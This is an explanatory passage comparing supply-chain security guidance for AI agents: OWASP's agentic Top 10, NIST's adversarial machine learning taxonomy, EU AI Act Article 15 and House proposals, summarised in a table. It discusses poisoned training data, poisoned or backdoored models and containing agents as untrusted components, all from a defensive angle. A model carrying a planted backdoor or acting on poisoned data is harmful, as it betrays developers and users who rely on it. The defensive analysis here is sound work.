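The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The fourth entry covers the agentic supply chain, including third-party models, tools and prompts. OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of these components, accepting them only from trusted sources, checking signatures, pinning versions and running sensitive agents in a sandbox. It also advises having a way to quickly disable a compromised component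 everywhere it is used.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy that mainly gives developers common names for attacks. It lists poisoned data and poisoned models as separate supply-chain attacks on generative AI. Its suggested defences include scanning model files, using safer file formats and checking the hashes of downloaded data. It also suggests designing the application as if the model were untrusted, which for an agent means limiting the damage a harmful tool call could do.

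| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it asks of a developer who uses someone else's model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Take appropriate measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained models |
| OWASP's agentic list | No | Know, verify and pin every component, and be able to shut one off |
| NIST's taxonomy | No | Identify the possible attacks, check files and data, and treat the model as untrusted |
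| House chairs' proposals | Not unless the government adopts them | Disclose which models a product contains, and use no Chinese ones in federal contract work |

NIST's last suggestion is the most useful for agents because it doesn't require the developer to detect a backdoor, but many existing defences don't follow it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies of coding agents and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement, even though the risks grow with the agent's authority to act.

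None of the three documents sets a test that a model must pass. Under Article 15, a company will probably have to show that it took reasonable precautions, for instance with records of where the model came from, which version it tested and what the agent was allowed to do.
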